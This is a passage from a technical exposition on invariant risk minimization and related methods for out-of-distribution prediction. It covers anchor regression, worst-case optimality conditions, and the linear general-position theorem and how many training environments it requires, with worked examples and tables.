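If s has no upper limit, the worst-case risk is finite only when the bracket is zero. This requires b = 1 and a = 0, so Y = X2 is the only linear rule that meets the condition. When interventions could set X2 to any value, the same kind of argument left only Y = X1.

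The minimax argument fails here because no environment makes X2 independent of Y. The training environments, s = 10 and s = 20, are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the data which rule is better. The argument for the invariant predictor therefore depends on a judgement about which interventions could occur.

### Anchor regression and limited interventions

It is often realistic to assume that interventions on X2 are possible but limited. Gu and colleagues give the example of cows and camels that stand on ground of the usual colour in 95% of cases in one training environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores colour, which is sensible if the percentage might fall to 0%, but colour could still improve predictions in any new environment where the percentage is above 50%.

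Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a compromise for linear models. An anchor is a variable that nothing else in the model influences and that makes the data heterogeneous, such as a label for the environment. Let r be the prediction error, Y minus the predicted value. With environment labels as anchors and all variables centred, anchor regression minimizes

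(average variance of r within an environment) + γ × (average squared mean of r in an environment).

The parameter γ controls how strongly differences between environments count:

- γ = 0 ignores differences between the environments' means.
- γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data.
- As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches instrumental-variables regression, a method for estimating causal effects despite hidden common causes, provided that its solution is unique.

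Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the objective equals a worst-case risk over shifts, which are interventions that add an amount to some variables. The shifts must lie in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables in training, and γ limits their size. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as the factor that multiplies the observed heterogeneity.

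A version of Example 1 shows how this works. Keep s at 10, and let the environments shift X2 instead:

X2 ← Y + δ + Gaussian noise with variance 1,

where δ is 1 in one training environment and −1 in the other. The mean of r in an environment is −bδ, so the objective for the rule aX1 + bX2 is

10(1 − a − b)² + 10(1 − b)² + b² + γb².

In a new environment with shift δ, the risk is the same expression with δ² in place of γ. The objective is therefore the worst-case risk over all shifts with δ² ≤ γ. Its minimum is at b = 10/(11 + γ) and a = 1 − b. The table gives the risk of three of the solutions under shifts of different sizes.

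| Rule | Coefficient on X2 | Risk at δ = 1 | Risk at δ = 3 | Risk at δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training (γ = 1) | 0.83 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 70.4 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 0.50 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 |
| Y = X1 (limit of large γ) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With γ = 9, the rule protects against shifts up to three times as large as those in training. For shifts of that size, its risk is half that of Y = X1. The invariant rule is the best of the three only for much larger shifts.

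The analyst still has to choose γ. One suggestion in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* is to leave out each training environment in turn and choose the γ with the lowest worst-case error on the omitted environments. This works only if future shifts resemble the differences between the training environments.

The guarantee also holds if the anchor directly affects Y or a hidden variable, although the causal coefficients can then no longer be determined. But anchor regression responds only to differences in means. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains that a large γ encourages errors that are uncorrelated with the anchor. In the original Example 1, all variables have mean zero in both environments, so the errors of every linear rule are already uncorrelated with the anchor. The penalty is therefore zero, and the method returns the pooled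 rule for every positive γ.

Gu and colleagues interpolate between the pooled and the causal solution in another way, by adding to the pooled squared error a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient. The penalty is heavier for variables whose inclusion could make predictions vary more between environments. With a small penalty weight, the estimator stays close to pooled training, and with a large enough weight it reaches the causal solution under their identification conditions. For each weight in between, the solution is optimal for the worst case in an ellipse-shaped set of possible changes, which allows more change in the unstable directions than in the stable ones.

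Simulations by Kühne and colleagues show the same trade-off. An adversary could change two input variables up to a chosen limit. A linear predictor that used all the variables performed well when the limit was low, but its error rose sharply as the limit increased. The errors of predictors based on the parents or the stable blanket stayed constant.

### When solutions of the bi-level problem are optimal

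The minimax argument assumes the invariant set is known. Invariant risk minimization has to find its representation from the training environments, so the argument alone doesn't guarantee that the method minimizes worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that under four conditions every solution of the bi-level problem has the lowest worst-case risk.

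They use the same set of environments as the minimax argument, with a fixed distribution of Y given X_S and no other restriction. The representation Φ and the classifier w may be any continuous functions. For squared loss, the conditions are:

1. The continuous representations that are invariant in the training environments are exactly those that are invariant in all environments.
2. The training environments together cover every possible value of X_S.
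3. The feature space has more dimensions than X_S.
4. The probability density of Y given X_S is continuous.

The central step of the proof shows that a representation that is invariant in all environments can depend only on X_S. Suppose instead that Φ gives different features to two inputs (u, t) and (u, t′), which have the same value of X_S but different values of X_T. Choose a range N that contains Y with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 when X_S = u. Condition 4 ensures that there is such a range. Now consider two environments that both hold X_S at u:

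- In the first, X_T is t when Y lies in N, and t′ otherwise.
- In the second, X_T is t′ when Y lies in N, and t otherwise.

Both environments are allowed because X_T may depend on Y in any way. Given the feature value Φ(u, t), Y is in N with probability 1 in the first environment and probability 0 in the second. Φ is therefore not invariant, which contradicts the assumption.

Condition 1 extends this result to representations that are invariant only in training, so every solution of the bi-level problem is a function of X_S alone. If a solution differed from the conditional expectation g at some value of X_S, it would also differ nearby, because both functions are continuous. By condition 2, some training environment has data in that region, so g would have a lower summed risk. Conditions 3 and 4 ensure that the method can select g, because the features can contain a copy of X_S and w can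 equal g. As many feature dimensions as X_S has would be enough for this step. Every solution therefore has the same worst-case risk as g, which the minimax argument shows is the lowest possible.

For classification with cross-entropy, the theorem replaces condition 4 with the requirement that at least two labels have positive probability at every value of X_S. If X_S determined the label, no environment could make X_T depend on the label while X_S stayed fixed, and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore does not cover tasks in which the invariant features determine the label.

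Toyota and Fukumizu define invariance by the full conditional distribution of Y, which they acknowledge differs from the original definition. The two definitions agree for binary labels, but the theorem does not cover Example 1, where the variance of Y given X1 changes.

Condition 1 takes the hardest part of the problem as given. It fails in the variant of Example 1, where the bi-level problem selects a rule that uses X2 and has infinite worst-case risk. Toyota and Fukumizu note that no sufficient conditions for condition 1 are known in their setting, and call its feasibility an important unsolved problem for all methods based on invariance. The original paper's linear theorem gives an answer for a narrower class of models.

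The guarantee also applies only to exact solutions of the bi-level problem, and not to the gradient-penalty version.

### Choosing between invariant predictors

Even if training reveals exactly the right invariances, the objective can select the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed an example with two inputs, X1 and X2, that take the values −1, 0 and 1, and a label Y that is −1 or 1. Each value of X1 has probability 1/3 in every environment. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, and −1 or 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each, where θ lies between −1/6 and 1/3 and varies between environments. The model satisfies

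E[Y | X1] = 0.3·X1 and E[Y | X2] = 0.3·X2

in every environment, while the expectation of Y given both inputs changes with θ. The predictors 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 are therefore both invariant, but no invariant predictor uses both inputs. For almost every choice of two or more training environments, the predictors that are invariant in training are exactly those that are invariant in all environments.

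With risk defined as half the mean squared error, 0.3·X1 has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, and 0.3·X2 has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all training environments, the objective is lower for 0.3·X2. For example, the risk of 0.3·X2 is 0.461 when θ = −0.1. But as θ approaches 1/3, X2 becomes 0 almost always, and the risk of 0.3·X2 rises towards 0.5, the risk of the null predictor. So 0.3·X1 has the lower worst-case risk.

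Invariance fixes the average of Y at each feature value, but not how often informative feature values occur. A predictor can therefore stay correct on average at each feature value and still lose accuracy in environments where informative values are rarer. Requiring the features and Y to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select 0.3·X1 here, but Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict in general, because no representation can satisfy it if the distribution of Y changes.

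The example does not contradict Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, because the example's environments differ only in θ. If they included every distribution with the same distribution of Y given X1, X2 would not be invariant. Toyota and Fukumizu object that the example was constructed to produce the failure, but restricted sets of environments are common, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

Learned representations can also exploit a pattern in how the training interventions act. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, each environment has its own shift δ, which affects both inputs:

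- Y ← Gaussian noise with variance 1
- X1 ← δ + Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1
- X2 ← δ + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The difference X1 − X2 does not depend on δ, so Φ(x) = x1 − x2 is invariant in training. The best predictor on this feature is (X1 − X2)/3, with a risk of 2/3. A constant prediction of zero has a risk of 1, so the predictor based on the difference achieves a lower value of the objective. If a new environment replaces X1 with independent noise of variance 1 but still shifts X2, the risk of (X1 − X2)/3 rises to 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, which is 4 when δ = 5, while the risk of the constant prediction is still 1.

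Methods that select whole variables would avoid the failure in this example because they would reject both X1 and the pair {X1, X2}. But if the shift always affects both inputs equally, these methods miss a reliable reduction in risk from 1 to 2/3. Kühne and colleagues prefer to select variables because their setting allows a wide range of interventions, and they accept that learned functions can be better when the interventions belong to a known, restricted class.

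### When the stable blanket is worst-case optimal

The stable blanket has the lowest risk in each environment among predictors that don't use the forbidden descendants (the children of Y that interventions act on, and everything those children affect). A predictor that uses forbidden descendants could still have a lower worst-case risk. Kühne and colleagues give two conditions, and either one is enough to rule this out.

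The first condition requires that for every environment e there is another environment e′ in which the variables in the stable blanket have the same distribution as in e, and the forbidden descendants add no information about Y to that in the other variables. The stable blanket then gives the best possible prediction from the inputs in e′. Its risk is the same in e and e′, so every other predictor has at least that risk in e′. This is the minimax argument again, but it requires far fewer environments than the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

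The second condition concerns the causal graph and the strength of the interventions. If interventions act on one child of Y and that child affects another, interventions must also act directly on the other child. For every environment, there must also be one in which independent noise replaces the assignments of all the children open to intervention, while the other assignments stay the same.

Interventions only need to approach the required strength. In Example 1 with s fixed at 10, the stable blanket is X1 if interventions can change the variance v of the noise in X2. The best predictor from both inputs has a risk of 10v/(10 + v), which is 0.91 for v = 1, 9 for v = 90 and 9.9 for v = 990. Since v has no upper limit, this risk approaches 10 as v grows, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than Y = X1. If v could not exceed 90, the best predictor for v = 90 would guarantee a risk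 of at most 9.

The graphical requirement matters because an intervention on one variable may not destroy the information about Y in another. In a counterexample by Kühne and colleagues, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and interventions can change how X2 depends on Y. X1 copies Y exactly when X2 = 0, and copies it with error probability p, below 1/2, when X2 = 1. Since X2 affects X1, both are forbidden descendants. The stable blanket is therefore empty, and its predictor always outputs 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. But X1 differs from Y with probability at most p under any intervention on X2. A predictor that uses X1 and assumes an error rate of p has a risk of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1. For squared loss, Kühne and colleagues proved that for every graph that violates the requirement, there is a model in which the stable blanket is not worst-case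 optimal.

When the first condition holds, using more information can raise the worst-case risk. In another example, Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If X2 = 1, X1 shows whether Y is at least 0, and if X2 = 0, X1 is a coin flip. Interventions can change how X2 depends on Y, so the stable blanket is again empty and the predictor based on it is always 0.

A rival predictor, from an earlier method, uses both inputs. It is the mean of Y given X1 in a hypothetical experiment where someone sets X2 without regard to Y. When X2 = 1, it predicts 1/2 if X1 = 1 and −1 if X1 = 0. When X2 = 0, it predicts 0. The table gives the mean squared errors.

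| Environment | Rival predictor | Stable blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Training: X2 = 1 in 3/4 of cases with Y = ±1 and 1/4 of cases with Y = 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| X2 = 1 exactly when Y = 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| X2 = 0 always | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rival has a much lower training error, so a method that selects by training error would choose it. But its worst-case error is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the stable blanket. It fails in the second environment because X2 = 1 occurs there only when Y = 0, while the rival predicts 1/2 when X2 = 1 and 0 otherwise.

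*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about predictors that treat the changeable variables as if someone had set them. It proves that such a predictor can have a higher worst-case risk when it uses all the stable variables than when it uses none. The argument of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues still applies when the predictor reduces to an ordinary conditional expectation, a condition that can be checked on the causal graph. For the remaining cases, the paper gives a method for calculating the worst-case risk of each subset of the stable variables and selects the subset with the lowest.

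## The linear theorem: environments in general position

Toyota and Fukumizu's guarantee assumes that whatever is invariant in the training environments is invariant everywhere. Theorem 9 in the 2019 paper proves a statement of this kind for linear models, provided there are enough training environments and they differ enough. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the learning problem doubly underspecified, because training covers only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. The theorem addresses the missing environments but not sampling error, because it treats the distribution in each training environment as known.

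### The linear model

The target depends on a group of latent variables Z1, and the inputs are a linear mixture of Z1 and another group, Z2:

Y = γᵀZ1 + ε

X = S(Z1, Z2)

The weights γ and the mixing matrix S are the same in every environment. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. A fixed matrix S̃ must also recover Z1 from the inputs, so that S̃X = Z1. Z2 is unrestricted and may be correlated with Z1 and with the noise differently in each environment.

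Example 1 fits this model with Z1 = X1, Z2 = X2 and γ = 1. The noise in Y is ε, and X2 is correlated with it because X2 is computed from Y. The inputs are not mixed, so S is the identity matrix. If someone recorded only the sum X1 + X2 and the difference X1 − X2, neither input would be a cause of Y, and no method that selects inputs could isolate X1, but a linear representation could recover it as half the sum of the two recorded inputs.

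Let d, d₁ and d₂ be the numbers of coordinates of X, Z1 and Z2. (The 2019 paper uses d for both X and Z1, which makes the sizes of its matrices inconsistent. Arjovsky gives them separate letters in his thesis.) The predictor that the method should find is

v* = S̃ᵀγ.

The predictor v* outputs v*ᵀX = γᵀZ1, the mean of Y given Z1, so its error is ε. Its risk in any environment, seen or unseen, is therefore the variance of ε there.

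Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen had proved that invariant causal prediction finds the causes in linear Gaussian models under certain kinds of intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the linear relation and the independent noise but drop the requirements for Gaussian data, a causal graph over the measured variables, and specific types of intervention. Their theorem instead requires a condition on how the training environments differ.

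### Assumption 8: linear general position

Suppose there are m training environments. They lie in linear general position of degree r, where r is a positive whole number, if

m > d − r + d/r

and if, for every non-zero vector x with d coordinates,

dim span{E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε] : e is a training environment} > d − r.

The matrix E_e[XXᵀ] contains the average products of pairs of inputs in environment e, and the vector E_e[Xε] contains the average product of each input with the noise. Combined with x, they give one vector per environment. The span of these vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. The degree r will be the rank of the representation.

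The condition is easier to read in terms of gradients. For a linear predictor v with squared loss, half the gradient of the risk is E_e[XXᵀ]v − E_e[XY]. Since Y = v*ᵀX + ε, this equals

E_e[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E_e[Xε],

which is the vector in the assumption with x = v − v*. General position therefore means that for every predictor other than v*, the gradients of the training risks point in more than d − r independent directions.

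Splitting one large data set at random produces two halves with the same distribution and the same gradients, so the second half adds no new direction. Splitting the data by the value of some variable produces different environments, but it can destroy the invariance. For example, dividing the data of Example 1 by whether Y is positive or negative would change the mean of Y given X1. The assumption on gradients is therefore useful only together with the linear model, which guarantees that there is an invariance to find.

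The assumption concerns only averages of products, so it does little to restrict where the data lie. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) notes that it excludes only environments that are too similar in this linear sense. Multiplying an environment's E_e[XXᵀ] and E_e[Xε] by the same positive number changes the length of its vector but not the direction. The paper uses this to show that bounded variables can also satisfy the assumption. Training environments confined to a limited region can therefore be enough to identify a linear predictor that works far outside it.

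### Theorem 9 and its proof

Let Φ be a d × d matrix of rank r, with r > 0. According to Theorem 9, if at least d − r + d/r training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, then the normal equations

Φ E_e[XXᵀ] Φᵀw = Φ E_e[XY]

hold in every training environment if and only if Φ elicits the invariant predictor Φᵀw in all environments. The normal equations state that w is the best linear classifier on Φ, so the left half of the equivalence is feasibility.

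The theorem is stated for at least d − r + d/r environments, but Assumption 8 requires more than that number. With two inputs (d = 2) and r = 1, the theorem's wording allows three environments, while the assumption requires at least four. The mismatch doesn't affect the result, because environments in general position satisfy the stricter count by definition.

The main part of the proof starts from a feasible pair (Φ, w).

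1. Substituting Y = v*ᵀX + ε gives E_e[XY] = E_e[XXᵀ]v* + E_e[Xε].
2. Moving everything to one side turns the normal equations into Φq_e = 0, where q_e = E_e[XXᵀ](Φᵀw − v*) − E_e[Xε].
3. Each q_e therefore lies in the nullspace, or kernel, of Φ. Since Φ has rank r, its kernel has dimension d − r.
4. Suppose that Φᵀw differs from v*. Then x = Φᵀw − v* is not zero, and by general position the vectors q_e span more than d − r dimensions. They cannot all fit into the kernel.

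This contradiction leaves only Φᵀw = v*. The other direction of the theorem is immediate, because the training environments are among all environments.

The argument uses only the condition on the span, not the number d − r + d/r, whose purpose becomes clear only in Theorem 10.

The proof also establishes slightly less than the theorem states. It identifies the predictor Φᵀw but does not show that w remains the best classifier on Φ in an unseen environment. Suppose X2 in Example 1 is noise unrelated to Y in both training environments. Then Φ(x) = x with w = (1, 0) is feasible, and general position of degree 2 holds. In an unseen environment where X2 ← Y + noise, a different w on the same features would have a lower risk, so Φ does not elicit an invariant predictor there.

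This hardly matters for prediction. The predictor is still Y = X1, and the single-row representation v*ᵀ elicits it in every environment because E_e[v*ᵀXε] = E_e[γᵀZ1ε] = 0. But Φ is not guaranteed to have discarded Z2, which matters to anyone who fits a new classifier on the learned features.

### Theorem 10: how often general position fails

Checking a condition for every non-zero x is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it almost always holds. For any fixed vectors E_e[Xε], the combinations of matrices E_e[XXᵀ] that violate general position form a set of measure zero (Theorem 10). Matrices drawn at random from a distribution with a density would therefore violate it with probability zero.

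The proof works by counting dimensions. For a given x, the vectors of the m environments form the rows of an m × d matrix G(x). General position requires G(x) to have rank greater than d − r for every non-zero x.

As x varies over its d coordinates, G(x) traces out a set of dimension at most d. This set lies in the space of all m × d matrices, which has md dimensions. To specify a matrix of rank k in that space, we can choose k independent rows freely, which takes kd numbers, and write each of the other m − k rows as a weighted sum of them, which takes k numbers per row. The matrices of rank k therefore have k(m + d − k) dimensions, and they fall short of the full space by

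md − k(m + d − k) = (m − k)(d − k).

Two sets in a large space usually miss each other if their dimensions add up to less than the dimension of the space, as two lines in a room usually do. The set traced out by G(x) therefore misses the matrices of rank k if

(m − k)(d − k) > d.

For k = d − r, this inequality is r(m − d + r) > d, or m > d − r + d/r, which is where the d/r term in Assumption 8 comes from. For smaller k, both factors in the product are larger, so the inequality still holds.

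The printed proof is stated only for ranks below d − r, but the assumption requires a rank above d − r, so rank d − r must also be excluded. The same count excludes it, because the printed chain of inequalities still holds at k = d − r. The count also shows why the number of environments must be strictly larger than d − r + d/r. If the two were equal, the dimensions would add up exactly, and the sets could meet at isolated points, as two lines in a plane do.

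The proof uses Thom's transversality theorem, a result from differential topology, to replace "usually" with "for almost all matrices". Thom's theorem applies if small changes to the matrices E_e[XXᵀ] can move G(x) in every direction. This requires that for any non-zero x and any vector c there is a symmetric matrix D with Dx = c. We can construct D by rotating the coordinates so that no entry of x is zero, taking the diagonal matrix with entries c_i/x_i, and rotating back. The assumption excludes x = 0 because no matrix has any effect there.

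Theorem 10 is weaker reassurance than it seems, because it treats the matrices E_e[XXᵀ] as free. In a structural equation model, a few parameters determine both E_e[XXᵀ] and E_e[Xε], so a whole family of models, such as the one in Example 1, can lie inside a set of measure zero.

### How many environments 20 inputs require

The table shows the requirement for d = 20.

| Rank r of Φ | d − r + d/r | Fewest environments |
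|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 28 | 29 |
| 5 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 |
| 19 | 2.05 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

A representation of higher rank needs fewer environments because its kernel is smaller. At rank 1, the kernel has 19 dimensions, so the gradients of a wrong predictor can point in up to 19 independent directions and still lie in it. At rank 20, the kernel contains only the zero vector, so every gradient must be zero. One regression on all 20 inputs would then have to be optimal in every environment, which is impossible if two environments have different optimal regressions.

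Arjovsky and colleagues find this encouraging, since representations of higher rank also discard less information. However, a feasible Φ of high rank may not exist. If Φᵀw = v*, the vectors q_e reduce to −E_e[Xε], so the kernel of Φ must contain E_e[Xε] for every training environment. Each independent direction in which the inputs are correlated with the noise lowers the highest possible rank by one.

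Suppose that ten of the 20 latent variables belong to Z2 and that their correlations with the noise span ten independent directions across the training environments. A feasible Φ that elicits v* then has rank at most 10, and the assumption requires at least 13 environments. Two environments are enough only if Φ has rank 20, which is possible only if no input is correlated with the noise in any training environment. In that case v* minimizes the risk in every training environment, so pooled training also finds it and invariant risk minimization isn't needed.

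Rank does not appear in the objective, and Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem does not establish what rank the objective's solutions will have. Theorem 4 partly answers this objection. The highest rank that a representation of an invariant predictor v can have is d minus the number of dimensions that v's gradients span. An analyst can search with a single multiplier, compute the gradients at the solution, and calculate this rank. With 13 environments and 20 inputs, gradients that span ten dimensions give rank 10, for which 13 environments are enough. If all 13 gradients are independent, the rank is only 7, for which the general-position assumption requires 16 environments.

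The theorem requires more environments than necessary. Step 4 of the proof compares only dimensions and does not use the fact that Φᵀw is a combination of the rows of Φ. Choosing the space spanned by r rows takes r(d − r) numbers, and choosing a predictor within it takes another r. Each environment contributes r equations, so the equations outnumber the unknowns when m > d − r + 1. The transversality argument still applies, because changes to E_e[XXᵀ] can move each Φq_e in any direction. For almost all matrices, this lowers the requirement from 40 to 21 environments at rank 1, and from 13 to 12 at rank 10.

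The number of environments the theorem requires grows with the number of inputs, d. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic because, they say, this number grows linearly with the number of parameters in Φ. But a 20 × 20 matrix Φ has 400 parameters, and the theorem never requires more than 2d environments, which is 40 in this case. Even so, few data sets with hundreds of inputs come from hundreds of distinct environments.

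### General position fails on Example 1

In Example 1 the noise in Y has variance s, and the averages in the assumption are

E_e[XXᵀ] = the matrix with rows (s, s) and (s, 2s + 1), and E_e[Xε] = (0, s).

For x = (x1, x2), the vector for an environment is therefore

q = (s(x1 + x2), s(x1 + 2x2 − 1) + x2).

At r = 2, the assumption requires at least two environments and a span of dimension at least 1, so q must be nonzero in at least one of them. For a given s, q is zero only at x1 = −s/(s + 1), x2 = s/(s + 1). This point changes with s, so no single point makes q zero in both the s = 10 and s = 20 environments, and they lie in general position of degree 2. But a representation of rank 2 is invertible, so it is feasible only if the regression on both inputs is the same in both environments. The regressions differ, so no feasible Φ of rank 2 exists and the theorem holds vacuously.

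At r = 1, the assumption requires at least four environments and a span of dimension 2. Take x = (x1, 0). Then

q = s(x1, x1 − 1),

and changing s only changes the length of this vector. All the vectors lie on one line, so the assumption fails however many values of s the training data include.

Two environments are still enough for the objective to select Y = X1, because only that rule and the null predictor are feasible. The assumption's failure is mostly harmless because the proof has slack. The vector x = (x1, 0) corresponds to the rule that predicts (1 + x1)·X1. If this rule is nonzero, any rank-one Φ that expresses it must be a multiple of (1, 0), and such a Φ maps q to zero only if x1 = 0, which gives the correct rule.

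The exception is x1 = −1, the null predictor. Here w = 0, so Φ doesn't have to be a multiple of (1, 0). It only has to map (1, 2) to zero, as Φ(x) = 2x1 − x2 does. The covariance of this feature with Y is 2s − 2s = 0 for every s, so w = 0 is the best linear classifier on it in every training environment. A feasible rank-one representation therefore leads to the wrong predictor. Theorem 9 would exclude this case under general position of degree 1, so that assumption must fail in Example 1. The null predictor is not optimal for the objective because its summed risk is higher, a fact the theorem does not use.

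*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) describes linear general position as a requirement of invariant risk minimization. Example 1 shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Environments that differ in more ways than those in Example 1, where a single number s controls two variances, can be in general position. Suppose X2 ← aY + noise, where the non-zero coefficient a and the variances of all three noise terms vary separately between environments. For every non-zero x, changing these four parameters can move q in any direction of the plane, so the dimension count from Theorem 10 applies. With four environments, the set of rank-1 matrices has (4 − 1)(2 − 1) = 3 fewer dimensions than the full matrix space. This is more than the two coordinates of x, so general position of degree 1 holds for almost every choice of the parameters.

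### More inputs than latent variables

An image has many more pixels than there are variables describing the scene. In the linear model, this corresponds to d > d₁ + d₂, so some inputs are exact linear combinations of others. The general position assumption in Theorem 9 is then too strong, although the theorem appears to cover this case because S̃ can still recover Z1.

If there are more inputs than latent variables, some non-zero vector x is orthogonal to the range of S, which contains every input vector that can occur. Then xᵀX = 0 always, so E_e[XXᵀ]x = 0 and only −E_e[Xε] is left. Because Z1 is independent of the noise, E_e[Xε] depends only on how the noise is correlated with Z2, and these vectors span at most d₂ dimensions. General position therefore requires d₂ > d − r, or

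r > d − d₂.

A representation that discards Z2 has to map to zero every direction in which Z2 affects the inputs. If there are d₂ such directions, its rank is at most d − d₂, which is too low. (If there are fewer, the span shrinks by the same amount and the conflict remains.)

Adding the redundant input X3 = X1 + X2 to Example 1 gives a concrete case. The vector x = (1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to every possible input, and for this x, q = −s(0, 1, 1). The q vectors therefore span one dimension in any collection of environments, so the assumption can hold only at r = 3. But a Φ that ignores X2 must map (0, 1, 1) to zero, so its rank is at most 2.

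The conflict extends beyond representations that discard Z2. If general position of degree r holds and there are redundant inputs, no representation of rank r is feasible. By the theorem, a feasible one would satisfy Φᵀw = v*, so its kernel would have to contain every E_e[Xε]. But the kernel has dimension d − r, and these vectors span more dimensions than that.

Theorem 10 does not contradict this, because redundant inputs make every matrix E_e[XXᵀ] singular, and singular matrices have measure zero. When the redundancy is exact and linear, the analyst can remove it by keeping a set of inputs, or combinations of inputs, with no exact linear relations among them, and then apply the theorem with a smaller d.

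### Near-failures and finite samples

Environments that only just satisfy general position are of little use when the averages are estimated. Ahuja and colleagues therefore strengthened the assumption for r = 1. Let Q(x) be the matrix whose columns are the vectors of the training environments. Under general position, these vectors must span the whole space, so the smallest eigenvalue of Q(x)Q(x)ᵀ must be positive for every non-zero x. The stronger assumption is that this eigenvalue exceeds a fixed positive bound whenever the squared length of x is at least ε.

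The finite-sample result also assumes bounded data and a finite list of candidate predictors that contains v* but no predictor close to zero, which excludes the null predictor. If the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε², the solutions of a gradient-constrained version of the problem lie within √ε of v* with high probability. The required number of examples also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

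The stronger assumption limits how accurate this guarantee can be. At x = 0 the columns of Q(x) are the vectors −E_e[Xε], which do not span the whole space because S̃ maps all of them to zero. The smallest eigenvalue is zero there and, by continuity, close to zero for x near zero. For any fixed set of environments, the condition fails once ε is small enough.

### The synthetic experiments

The simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues with ten causes and ten effects enlarge Example 1 by making X1 and X2 blocks of ten variables each. The weights that link X1 to Y and Y to X2 are random Gaussian numbers. A parameter e identifies the environment, and the three training environments have e = 0.2, 2 and 5, with 1,000 samples from each. Three choices with two options each give eight setups:

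- The inputs are either observed directly or scrambled by an orthogonal matrix S.
- Either there is no hidden common cause, or ten hidden variables affect X1, Y and X2.
- Either the variance of the noise in Y is e² and that of the noise in X2 is 1, or the reverse.

In their experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues used the gradient penalty instead of solving the exact bi-level problem, and chose the penalty's weight by cross-validation on the environment with e = 5. They compared the method with pooled training and invariant causal prediction. After undoing any scrambling, they measured the squared error of the estimated weights on the causes and the size of the estimated weights on the effects, which should be zero.

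*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that its method had the most accurate weights on both the causes and the effects in all eight setups, and that in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of pooled training. Invariant causal prediction had small errors in the weights on the effects but large errors in the weights on the causes.

The comparison with invariant causal prediction is unfair to that method, because only one of the eight setups meets all of its assumptions. Four setups violate them because the variance of the noise in Y changes across environments, from 0.04 to 25. Another three violate them because of scrambling or a hidden common cause. The comparison with pooled training is more informative, because pooled training fails here for the reason that invariant risk minimization is meant to address.

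Theorem 9 does not explain the good results either. In the four setups with hidden variables, X1 is correlated with the noise in Y, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. In the other four setups, a Φ that discards the whole block X2 has rank 10, and the general-position assumption would require 13 environments instead of the three used.

A different representation, of rank 19, comes closer to meeting the assumption. Without hidden variables, the noise in Y enters the ten effects in fixed proportions, so E_e[Xε] points in the same direction in every environment. A Φ that removes only this direction elicits the right predictor, and at rank 19 the assumption requires at least three environments. The condition on the span must also hold, but it fails in the two-variable example that these experiments extend.

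Arjovsky and colleagues suggest another explanation for success with so few environments. They believe that in some problems, the mean of Y given Φ(X) cannot be the same in even two environments unless Φ isolates the causal information. They expect that a larger class of classifiers w would reduce the number of environments needed.

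## How many environments are necessary, and what changes with nonlinear representations

The 2019 theorem gives a sufficient number of environments for linear models, but it doesn't establish what the objective selects with fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues answered this for classification, using the Gaussian model described earlier. It has d_c invariant features z_c and d_e environmental features z_e, whose means yμ_e and variances σ_e² change between environments.

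### Environments must outnumber environmental features

In the linear version of the problem, the input is a linear mixture from which z_c and z_e can be recovered, and Φ and w are linear too. The distributions in the E training environments are known exactly. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved two statements:

- If E > d_e, every feasible Φ with a nonzero classifier discards z_e, apart from degenerate choices of the parameters.
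- If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some feasible Φ uses z_e and has a lower risk than the best predictor based on z_c.

The best invariant predictor therefore solves the bi-level problem if and only if there are more environments than environmental features. With ten invariant and ten environmental features, that means 11 environments. The 2019 theorem asks for 13 if Φ has rank 10. (Rosenfeld and colleagues restate the earlier requirement as E > d_e + d_e/d_c, which would give 12, but this formula leaves out a 1.)

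The new result describes the solutions of the objective directly, so it avoids their objection that the 2019 theorem does not tie the rank of Φ to the objective. Unlike the 2019 theorem, it also gives a lower bound on the number of environments, below which the method fails.

### An example with two environmental features

Suppose both labels are equally common. There is one invariant feature, with mean y/2 and variance 1, and there are two environmental features, each also with variance 1. Given y = 1, the environmental features have means (1, 0) in the first training environment and (0, 1) in the second.

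The feature (z_e1 + z_e2)/√2 is the projection of z_e onto the direction (1, 1)/√2. Given y = 1, its mean is 1/√2 and its variance is 1 in both environments. The best logistic-regression coefficient, twice the mean divided by the variance, is therefore √2 in both. This makes the feature feasible, although neither z_e1 nor z_e2 is feasible alone.

The best predictor that combines this feature with z_c has log-odds z_c + z_e1 + z_e2. The table compares its accuracy with that of two simpler predictors, in training and in a new environment with environmental means (−1, −1).

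| Log-odds | Both training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| z_c | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| z_e1 + z_e2 | 76.0% | 7.9% |
| z_c + z_e1 + z_e2 | 80.7% | 19.3% |

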